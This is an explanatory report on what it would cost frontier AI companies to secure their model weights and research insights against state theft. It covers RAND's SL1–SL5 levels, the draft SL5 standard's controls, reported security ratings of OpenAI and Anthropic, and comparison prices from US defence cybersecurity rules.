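# The cost of securing frontier AI companies against theft by states

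## Security levels, attackers and the kinds of cost

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable AI models of their time. A foreign intelligence service might want to steal their trained models or the research knowledge that went into making them. Protecting either one against the most capable states takes guarded buildings, specialised hardware, vetted staff and working habits that slow research down. The total cost is uncertain, partly because some of the necessary products do not exist yet. No company, government or research group appears to have published an itemised dollar estimate for the highest levels of protection. Anyone estimating the cost has to work from partial evidence, and must first decide what the company is protecting, against whom, and what counts as a cost.

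### What a thief gains by copying a model

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs become useful, and the finished weights hold the model's capabilities. Most of the vocabulary for protecting them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND.

Weights are attractive to a thief because they are the product of everything expensive in a model's development, including the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the model, while a thief with the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200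 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (pieces of words) with a trained model. The money that trained GPT-4 would therefore pay for more than 15 trillion tokens from a stolen copy. Both models are now old. Protothema, a Greek news outlet, puts the investment behind the most powerful models of late 2026 in the billions of dollars, and adds that a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. That risk gives governments, and not only shareholders, a reason to care about the theft.

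A state that steals a large model's weights still needs many chips to serve the model to many users, and it can't learn from the weights alone how to build the next model. RAND's scale leaves out that knowledge (algorithmic insights, such as training methods), along with training data and source code. RAND had a practical reason for this limit. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes and few people need to read them directly, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Many engineers need to know the model's architecture, however, and any of them could carry it out of the building in their head. The cost of meeting RAND's levels therefore covers only the protection of weights. A company that also wants to keep its research secret from a state needs further protection, and much of the extra burden probably falls on how its researchers talk to each other.

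### RAND's five levels and five attackers

RAND grades protection in five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, and defines each by the attacker it should stop. It rates attackers on a matching scale of Operational Capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Level | Attacker | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
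| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

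To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The experts helped to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it counters, and adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation. For example, against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance (RAND, 2024). Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Defences against these eight are part of the added cost of moving beyond SL3.

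The levels are cumulative, so SL5 includes every control in SL1 to SL4. Its controls range from strong passwords to complete isolation of the stored weights from outside networks. RAND observes that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level, but its benchmarks list measures without prices.

SL5 is also defined more tentatively than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations by its class of attacker, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by its own class. A company that pays for SL5 therefore gets a defensible claim to security, but no assurance that the claim would hold against a determined state. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Several SL5 measures still needed development, so the cost of SL5 includes research and development.

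The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some held that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, in which case a company that spends more is wasting its money. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so no amount of spending would achieve SL5. Putting a dollar figure on SL4 or SL5 therefore requires assuming that both groups are wrong and that the measures on RAND's list provide roughly the protection the list assigns to them. That assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested it in public.

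### The attacker's billion dollars

RAND describes an OC5 operation as comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion for that one operation. This is the attacker's budget and doesn't directly measure what a defender would have to spend to reach SL5.

RAND's ceiling of $1 billion and 1,000 experts for a single operation gives a sense of which states could mount one. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so an operation at the ceiling would have taken up to about 27 percent of that year's budget. North Korea's reported spending on cyber operations, around $400 million to $800 million, is below the ceiling. Staff are less of a constraint for the largest states. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and 1,000 experts would be less than one percent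 of them, though few of the 175,000 would be skilled enough.

The defender's costs cannot be calculated from the attacker's budget. The attacker needs one way in, while the defender has to close all of them, and RAND warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. States also reuse their tools. An analyst might estimate that a method for breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns one pays far less to use it again, so an operation's budget understates the resources behind it. Both points suggest that a defender might have to spend more than the attacker does. But a defender can sometimes defeat an expensive attack cheaply, for instance by never connecting a machine to a network. What the defender pays depends mostly on how many sites, machines and people it has to cover, and the definition of OC5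 specifies none of these. The total could be well under a billion dollars or several billion.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose summary Daily Sabah carried, could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, was harsher, telling the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). An Israeli account of the story, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, notes that the reporting contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

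Ratings like these deserve some caution, even from well-informed assessors. RAND offered its benchmarks as guidance, explicitly not as a compliance regime, and it calls deciding whether a real system conforms to them "a challenging and even controversial task". The rating "at or just below SL3" is a judgement, and another assessor might have chosen one half a level higher or lower.

The evidence is better for Anthropic, because the company itself has said that its security standard does not cover some state attackers. The standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and first took effect in May 2025 with the release of the model Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report from that month, says that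 ASL-3 covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can chain together software flaws that nobody else knows about. By the blog's account, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of protecting against those two groups. Gupta reports the same concession.

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales. SL3 is supposed to hold against insider threats, while ASL-3 lets a company leave its most sophisticated insiders aside. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall a little short of SL3, which fits the anonymous rating rather well. There is less public evidence about OpenAI. Protothema reports that the company says it gives the security of its models high priority and defends them in several layers, but neither statement is enough to place it on RAND's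 scale. Anthropic's remark about the whole industry also covers OpenAI, but Anthropic is a competitor and presumably cannot see much of OpenAI's defences.

If the ratings are about right, both companies are roughly one level short of SL4 and two short of SL5. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, notes that the company names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

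### Four kinds of cost

Security spending reaches a company's accounts in different ways, and some of it never reaches them.

**One-off capital** is money the company spends once to build, buy or develop something, such as a shielded room, a separate network, a redesigned data centre or a device that no vendor yet sells.

**Yearly running cost** is what the company pays for as long as the protection lasts, mainly salaries for guards, security engineers, investigators and teams that test its systems by attacking them. This cost will probably rise even if the target security level stays the same. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight security to get harder because new computing sites come online with uneven security, attackers improve faster than defences mature, and theft becomes more attractive as the company closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

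**Lost computing performance** arises when protection makes computers do less useful work, for instance because some of their capacity goes to encrypting data. This loss is fairly easy to convert into money. Suppose, for illustration, that a company owns $10 billion of computing equipment and that protection reduces its output by 5 percent. To restore that output, the company needs $10 billion divided by 0.95, or about $10.53 billion of equipment. The extra equipment costs about $530 million, excluding electricity.

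**Delay** is the value a company loses when security slows its research, its training runs or the release of a product. It is the hardest of the four costs to price and may be the largest. According to ynet, Anthropic has said that it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, among other steps to tighten security. The value of those weeks does not appear on any invoice. A company loses little if customers wait, but a great deal if they sign with a rival in the meantime or if the rival's research pulls ahead for good. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures in SL4 and SL5 that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture.

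Lost performance and delay are easy to count twice. If the protected machines run 5 percent slower, the company can buy more machines and finish on time, or keep the machines it has and finish late. An estimate should not include both the extra machines and the delay.

### Added security cost

A total for SL5 means little until somebody says what it is a total *over*. AI companies would spend heavily on security even if no state were interested in them, because their models are worth money to ordinary thieves and competitors. The useful figure is the added security cost: what a level costs beyond what the company would spend anyway. Over a period of *T* years, and leaving out inflation and interest,

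$$A = (K_L - K_0) + T\,(R_L - R_0) + P + D$$

Here *K* is the one-off capital cost and *R* is the yearly running cost, each at the target level *L* and in the baseline *0*. *P* is the value of the additional computing performance the company loses, and *D* is the cost of the additional delay.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the baseline matters. A company with one data centre already plans to spend $5 million a year on guards and $3 million a year on encrypting stored data. A consultant's SL5 plan for the site would cost $25 million a year: $12 million for guards, $3 million for the same encryption, and $10 million for staff to run a new isolated network. The added security cost is $17 million a year, because the company would have spent the other $8 million anyway. Quoting the full $25 million as the cost of SL5 would overstate the added cost by nearly half.

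The baseline is harder to see at real companies. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic describes in its August risk report, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, and hardware security keys. All three have counterparts in RAND's benchmarks, so an estimate of Anthropic's cost to reach SL5 should exclude them to the extent that they already work. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell how complete those controls are.

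If OpenAI and Anthropic have not quite reached SL3, as the reported ratings suggest, the cost of SL5 should include the cost of finishing SL3 only if the companies would not otherwise finish it. It seems likely that they would, to keep out criminals and competitors, given what they have to lose. But careful analysts can disagree about this and arrive at different totals for the same company and the same list of measures.

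The evidence for estimating these terms is uneven. Published security standards set out what a company would have to buy, but mostly without prices. Governments and regulated industries have paid for comparable protection, such as rooms for classified work, but an estimator has to adjust those prices for different buildings and different work. Engineers have measured how much some hardware protections slow a machine down, which is the firmest evidence available but covers only one kind of cost. The AI companies have disclosed a little of what they have spent and given up. Estimates of how much strict security would slow research rest mainly on the judgement of people who know the work. Where there is no evidence of any of these kinds, an estimator has to assume a number. Readers can tell how far to trust a total only if it separates the assumed numbers from those that were measured, borrowed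 from other sectors or based on judgement.

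## What published security standards require

Anyone estimating the cost of SL3, SL4 or SL5 can start from three RAND studies and a draft standard by the SL5 Task Force, an industry group. These documents don't give prices, but an estimator can use them to work out which costs are one-off, which recur, and what makes each grow.

### From SL3 to SL4

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security requirements, called controls, to defend against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue maintained by NIST, the US government's standards institute, and designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months. A company could hardly commission a new chip or build a shielded data centre in that time, so most of the cost of SL3 must lie in staff, software and changes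 to working routines.

RAND's 2024 benchmark is more useful for quantities. At SL3, RAND calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. A company of 300 would need 24 security staff, and a company of 5,000 would need 250. RAND also calls for other measures with recurring costs. Guards search the premises for intruders as often as every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month. Employees with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and an elite outside team receives substantial funding to attack the company's systems.

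RAND also caps the number of people who can work closely with the weights. No more than 100 may run their own code on them with limited output, 50 may access them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Writing the caps into a policy costs almost nothing. The expense comes from rebuilding tools, because much existing software for debugging models or studying how they work internally needs full access to the weights.

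At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines wherever a single breach could expose the weights, and it relies on specialized hardware instead. The company must keep the weights in a physically separate setup, and every connection to the outside must pass through a simple, purpose-built device that cannot run arbitrary code. While the model runs, confidential computing (hardware protection that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the host machine) must guard the weights. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide all this, and it rules out any cloud provider that does not keep the company's machines in a separate room. A developer that rents most of its computing may therefore have to move its systems, which a developer with its own buildings would avoid.

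Some of SL4's requirements involve development work whose cost barely depends on the company's size. Popular machine-learning software relies on so much outside code that it would probably fail RAND's security review, so a company would have to secure it or write a replacement. Other requirements are ongoing. Guards and electronic systems must prevent any one or two people from reaching the protected setup without further approval, and staff with direct access to the weights must go through a programme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons.

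For a company that sells access to its models, the most expensive item at SL4 could be a limit on output. RAND suggests that hardware should hold everything leaving the protected setup in a year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 percent, so that a thief could not send out a full copy in any useful time. For a model of one terabyte, that works out at

$$\frac{0.05 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{3.15 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}} \approx 1{,}600\ \text{bytes per second}$$

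A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so the setup could send about 400 tokens per second, enough for perhaps a few dozen simultaneous conversations. A larger model would allow a proportionally higher rate. A company with millions of customers would still have to raise the limit, which weakens the protection, or run many separate setups, which multiplies costs. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. RAND wants more research before anyone sets the threshold.

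RAND's SL5 benchmark adds complete network isolation of stored weights, mathematical verification of key hardware, bodyguards for executives, and software and hardware that the company makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. It also requires eight independent security layers, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. A sensible company will build its cheapest layers first, so the last four probably cost more than the first four.

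### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, has produced a more detailed list for SL5. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls. RAND's SL3 framework has more, at 262, because the SL5 draft covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead. The full standard will add these measures to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

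The draft also assumes a developer close to automating its own AI research, which Thiergart and colleagues argue would increasingly earn its return from using the model internally. The protected network has no connection to the outside world, so a company could not sell access over the internet to a model kept on it. It would have to forgo that revenue or run a copy of the model under weaker protection. RAND exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation and recommends developing special hardware that could serve them at SL5. Lost sales therefore appear on neither list, though for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue they could exceed all the listed costs combined.

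The draft divides its measures into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. For network security, the company builds an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. This network can span several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted lines. It contains one or more Weight Enclaves, the most isolated zones, where systems train, run or study the protected models. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, as at SL4, and people carry larger transfers on encrypted disks.

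Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. That would cost a developer almost nothing if its largest training run fits in one facility, but a developer that relies on several data centres at once might need to build a new one.

Each link between sites needs four encryption devices, two in series at each end. The two in each pair must come from different suppliers in case one supplier's product has a flaw. Connecting four sites directly to one another takes six links and 24 devices. Connecting them through one of the four sites reduces this to three links and 12 devices. Traffic from a Weight Enclave must also run through hardened conduit with alarms when it leaves the shielded area, so longer cable routes cost more.

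Physical security extends well beyond the enclaves, because every machine on the SL5 Network, even a terminal in a remote office, must be in a "Red Zone". The company builds these zones to the US government's rules for SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, generally without windows. Shielding blocks radio emissions and dedicated electrical equipment hides patterns in power use, to satisfy TEMPEST, the US standards on signals that leak from equipment. People enter through a chamber with two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the open, so a remote site would probably need its own guards around the clock.

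Racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the racks need the full rating. They also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which could change a construction budget considerably.

Machine security requires AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, to protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them. Each chip needs a built-in identity that it can prove cryptographically, controls on who can read its memory, encrypted connections to other chips, and protection against physical tampering. It must run only code that carries an approved digital signature. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they depend on the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks,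 and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks.

On current chips, an attacker who controls the host might also be able to leak the weights by combining small operations that are each authorised. One remedy is firmware that permits operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, engineers can merge many operations into a single program and verify that it leaks nothing. The company can do this without waiting for a chip vendor, but it makes the company's own software more complex, and engineers would presumably have to repeat much of the work whenever the model's design changed.

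The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The two highest levels add interviews with the employee and references. The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and a dedicated team watches for signs of insider threats.

The largest personnel cost may come from the rules on access to Red Zones. Only people with SenL-5 clearance may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people on site for all 168 hours of the week takes at least nine employees on 40-hour contracts, before allowing for holidays and illness. All terminals on the SL5 Network are also in Red Zones, so, read literally, the rules require every researcher who uses one to have the highest clearance or a constant escort.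 Thiergart and colleagues may not intend this, since they describe SenL-5 as the level for custodians of the weights. Anyone estimating the cost has to choose whether to assume that a few dozen custodians need the highest level of vetting or that most of the research staff do.

To secure its supply chain, a company must keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, and inspect critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering, for instance with X-rays. It must also screen training data, code and any other outside material that a model might read, because any of it could contain an attack. This material stays in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review whatever the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues call this screening an open research problem and judge the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A company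 would therefore have to pay for research that may not succeed, as well as for the staging area and reviewers.

The table sorts the main measures by how a company would pay for them. The draft does not classify them this way, so the last two columns are inferences from what each measure involves.

| Stream | Measure | One-off or recurring | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Air-gapped network with Weight Enclaves | One-off to build; recurring to run | Sites |
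| Network | Pairs of encryption devices between sites | Mostly one-off | Links between sites |
| Network | Hardware limits on data leaving an enclave | One-off | Enclaves; fixed development of new research tools |
| Physical | Red Zones: shielded, enclosed areas built to SCIF rules | One-off | Floor area, and so megawatts and office staff |
| Physical | Guards and alarm response | Recurring | Sites |
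| Physical | Shielded racks for protected models | One-off, possibly again with new equipment | Accelerators |
| Machine | Chips that keep the host out and resist tampering | One-off design; any extra price recurs with each purchase | Fixed research and development, then accelerators |
| Machine | Testing and signing of all code in an enclave | One-off tools; recurring review | Amount of new code |
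| Personnel | Vetting, repeat screening and monitoring | Recurring | Staff with access |
| Personnel | Two-person rule and escorts | Recurring | Sites and visits |
| Supply chain | Supplier reviews and hardware inspection | Recurring | Suppliers and accelerators |
| Supply chain | Screening of incoming data | Recurring | Volume of data; fixed research and development |

The fixed costs burden small developers most. Suppose, for illustration, that designing the security features into a chip and adapting the software cost $500 million. That would be $5,000 per chip for a developer with 100,000 accelerators, but $500 per chip for one with a million. A chip vendor that sold the same design to several developers could spread the cost further. Developers cannot share the cost of guards and vetting this way, because each company needs its own.

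### Paying years in advance

The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Task Force's web page about the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives a range of three to six months. A company would therefore pay for readiness before it knows whether it will ever need SL5, and pay for activation only if it decides to go ahead.

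Most of the heavy capital spending goes to readiness, because a company can't build a shielded data centre, acquire the chips or set up an organisation able to vet hundreds of people in six months. Activation would include moving research onto the isolated network and restricting who can enter, and would probably cause much of the disruption to daily work. A company that prepares for SL5 and never activates it would avoid that disruption but would still have paid for the buildings.

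Chips have the tightest schedule. Chipmakers have to include the security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that a customer cannot influence a vendor's plans retroactively. Their draft appeared in March 2026, 22 months before the start of 2028 and 45 months before the end of 2029. A chip meant to be ready by the earlier date would need these features in its design almost immediately. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question, so a company could pay for everything else and still lack the hardware it needs for SL5.

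Thiergart and colleagues say that a company cannot add these capabilities at short notice, and they want TEMPEST protection designed into buildings as far as practicable. A developer that builds ordinary data centres now may later have to rebuild parts of them or replace them. Including the shielding from the start would probably cost less, but the company would have to pay for it at every site it might later want to protect this way.

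Those deadlines may be too late for the threat they are meant to address. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the default path, companies will probably have such researchers before they reach SL5. A company in that position could pay more to try to speed up construction, accept weaker protection for a while, or hold back its most capable models until the protection was ready, which would add a delay cost.

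### When the secret is in people's heads

The measures described so far mostly concern files and machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that research knowledge is harder to confine. A training method may exist as code, in a design document and in the memories of a dozen researchers. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in the study's workshop said that an insight as important as the attention mechanism in transformers, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

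Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such insights and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. A company first meets a suitable security level for its weights, which can reveal some of its methods, and then adds the measures for insights. The two levels need not match, so a company might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights only at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

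The additional cost depends on how strictly the company separates its staff from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle, so that fewer people know any complete method and fewer devices store it. ISL1 and ISL2 are close to good corporate practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 include shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. The measures at these two levels could take years to prepare and might need government support.

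Many of these restrictions require little equipment, but they slow collaboration, and some researchers decline to work under them. Vetting and monitoring also extend to anyone who knows something worth stealing. If a developer has 2,000 researchers and engineers, of whom 50 can reach the weights directly, protecting the weights might require close vetting of those 50, while protecting the research could require it of all 2,000.

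The draft SL5 standard covers both model weights and research, which may explain why it puts ordinary research terminals in Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues say that the choice of SCIF rules depends on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research. Soundproof walls, for example, do little to protect a file on a server but matter a great deal where researchers discuss a new training method. Two price quotes for "SL5" could therefore differ greatly if one covers only the weights and the other also covers research.

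A company can limit this cost by applying the strict rules only to insights that are likely to stay valuable for years. Others lose their advantage within weeks because rivals discover them independently or something better replaces them, and it makes little sense to reorganise a laboratory to protect those. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights deserve protection, so anyone estimating the cost has to guess how much of the research falls under the strict rules.

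### How the lists were made

All these lists rest on expert judgement, and the experts overlap. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed for its 2024 benchmarks, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, six in government information security and six in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and only two specialised in insider threats. RAND's study and the draft SL5 standard both acknowledge Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, and Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind. The draft also builds on RAND's definition of SL5. Agreement between the two documents on a measure is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

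The insight levels have a narrower base. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew mainly on 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. Participants rated each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. This method is reasonable for sorting attacks into rough groups but too coarse to show whether an expensive measure at ISL5 is worth its cost.

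Participation in the draft SL5 standard was broader. Thiergart and colleagues describe a technical group of 100 people, although the Task Force's web page gives a figure of about 50 across its technical and executive groups. They thank the security chief of OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, which does not imply that either endorsed the draft. AI companies have a reason to resist measures they would find too burdensome, while security specialists and suppliers may gain from a longer list of requirements. It is hard to say which influence was stronger, but the companies clearly did not get a lenient draft.

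The quantities in the lists are often examples rather than findings, and they are sometimes inconsistent with each other. To protect the weights at SL3, RAND suggests limiting total output through one type of interface to, for instance, less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which is less than 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests that each researcher could receive a quota of one gigabyte per month, but a single researcher who used the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year. An estimator who assumes the quota will therefore expect SL3 to restrict research much less than one who assumes the annual limit.

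RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, whereas the draft SL5 standard requires it only every 13 months at its highest clearance. The checks may differ in depth, but on frequency alone, screening would cost about twice as much at the lower security level. RAND's experts also disagreed on how many people should have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

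Several open questions in the draft could change the cost by more than any of these numbers. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They are also unsure whether any encrypted line between distant sites can withstand a state attacker. If none can, companies would have to carry data between sites on encrypted disks, and training across sites might become impossible. Under the draft, a company's own security chief can certify its buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Outside accreditation would probably add cost and time.

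These standards don't include prices, partly because they leave many of the details that determine cost to each company. A control in the NIST catalogue often contains blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to test a system or which parts of it to cover. The SL5 draft fills in some of these blanks and leaves others to each company. Even a complete control can't specify how many sites, racks or employees a company has, so an estimator has to supply those counts and find unit prices elsewhere. None of RAND's groups of interviewees consisted of builders or cost estimators. No vendor appears to sell an accelerator that meets the whole SL5 list, so there is no market price to use for one.

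## Prices from classified facilities and regulated industries

When a security measure for AI has no price, an estimator can look for someone who already buys something similar. Defence contractors pay to keep state hackers out of their networks, and government agencies pay for background investigations of people who handle secrets. The estimator then corrects the borrowed price for date, scale and stringency:

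$$C = p \times d \times n \times s$$

Here *p* is the price in the original field, *d* is the change in prices since then, *n* is the number of units the AI company needs, and *s* is how much more demanding its version of the measure is. Inflation is easy to look up, but *n* and *s* are usually guesses, and their errors multiply. If each could be twice or half its assumed value, the true cost could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to four times it.

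A fee is money that customers actually pay, although a government may set it below cost, while a published compliance cost is usually a forecast. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, compares seven US compliance regimes in fields from nuclear power to payment cards. It notes that regulators must assess the likely costs before imposing security requirements on an industry, as the Department of Homeland Security did for chemical plants. The agency produces these official estimates before anyone has complied, and it usually wants the rule to go ahead.

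### What defence contractors pay to resist state hackers

The most useful forecast of this kind is in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a rule for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and Level 2 has 110. Level 3 adds 24 to reduce the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are expert, well-funded attackers, such as state intelligence services, who may combine hacking with physical intrusion and deception.

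The Department's estimates per company, in 2023 dollars, are:

| Item | Larger contractor | Small contractor |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of the 24 Level 3 requirements | $21.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Yearly cost of maintaining them | $4.12 million | $490,000 |
| Level 3 assessment, every three years | $39,021 | $9,050 |
| Level 2 assessment by an outside firm, every three years | $112,345 | $101,752 |

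The one-off cost covers hardware, software and the labour to install them. The yearly cost covers recurring fees and the labour to keep the technology up to date. For both sizes of company, it is slightly under a fifth of the one-off cost. That ratio may apply to AI developers better than the amounts themselves do. A developer that spent $100 million on similar systems could expect to spend very roughly $20 million a year maintaining them, not counting guards.

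The table leaves out the cost of implementing Level 2. Contracts had required those 110 measures since the end of 2017, so the Department of Defense assumed that companies had already paid for them. But its inspector general had found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the required measures. According to Mitch and colleagues, some lacked even multifactor authentication. Such a company would have to pay for the missing Level 2 measures as well as everything in the table. The Department's baseline is reasonable for measuring the effect of a new rule, but it understates what many companies would have to spend.

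The Level 3 figures also describe very few companies, since the Department's example for the programme's second year assumes that only five larger contractors and 45 small ones will be assessed. The Department's experts based the estimates on internal knowledge and public comments. After companies complained that the estimates for an earlier version of the programme were too low, the Department allowed for consultants, outsourced IT and longer preparation. Some companies still objected that the new figures left out costs. It is therefore probably safer to treat $21.1 million as a low estimate than as a midpoint.

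Assessments are cheap by comparison. At Level 2, $52,056 of a larger contractor's bill goes to the outside firm, for 200 hours at $260.28 an hour. At Level 3, the government's assessors charge nothing, and the $39,021 covers the contractor's own staff time. Even if an SL5 assessment took a hundred times as much work as one at Level 2, it would cost about $11 million. Cost is therefore a weak reason to let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, as the draft SL5 standard does.

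The wait for an assessor could cost more. The Department's assessors usually schedule their visits three to six months ahead. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, has had such trouble keeping up with applications that some agencies have used unauthorised services. An AI company that had to keep a finished data centre idle for three months while awaiting accreditation would lose far more than the assessor's fee.

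### Why small firms pay more for their size

The Department expects a small contractor to pay 13 percent as much as a larger one to implement Level 3, because its systems are simpler, but 91 percent as much for the Level 2 assessment. Small firms tend to rely on outside consultants, whom the Department prices at $260.28 an hour, while a larger contractor can give much of the work to its own IT specialist at $97.49 an hour.

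Even the lower implementation cost, $2.7 million, is a heavy burden for a very small company. It comes to $67,500 per employee at a firm of 40 people, compared with $4,220 per employee for a contractor of 5,000 that spends $21.1 million. Most of the companies affected by the programme are small. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*, a law firm's summary of a related rule from September 2025, cites the government's estimate of more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small. Only a small subset of these companies will need Level 3.

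The experience of small firms fits these numbers. According to Mitch and colleagues, many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that the rules for classified information and defence cybersecurity keep them out of government contracting. Few have a security team. After the initial expense, they still have to upgrade systems, revise security plans, train employees and undergo regular assessments, and some give up defence work or never start it. Many small health care providers similarly lacked the expertise to complete the risk assessment required by US rules on medical records. For defence contracting, the government offers free counselling and training, which makes the rules easier to follow, but companies still have to pay for the equipment.

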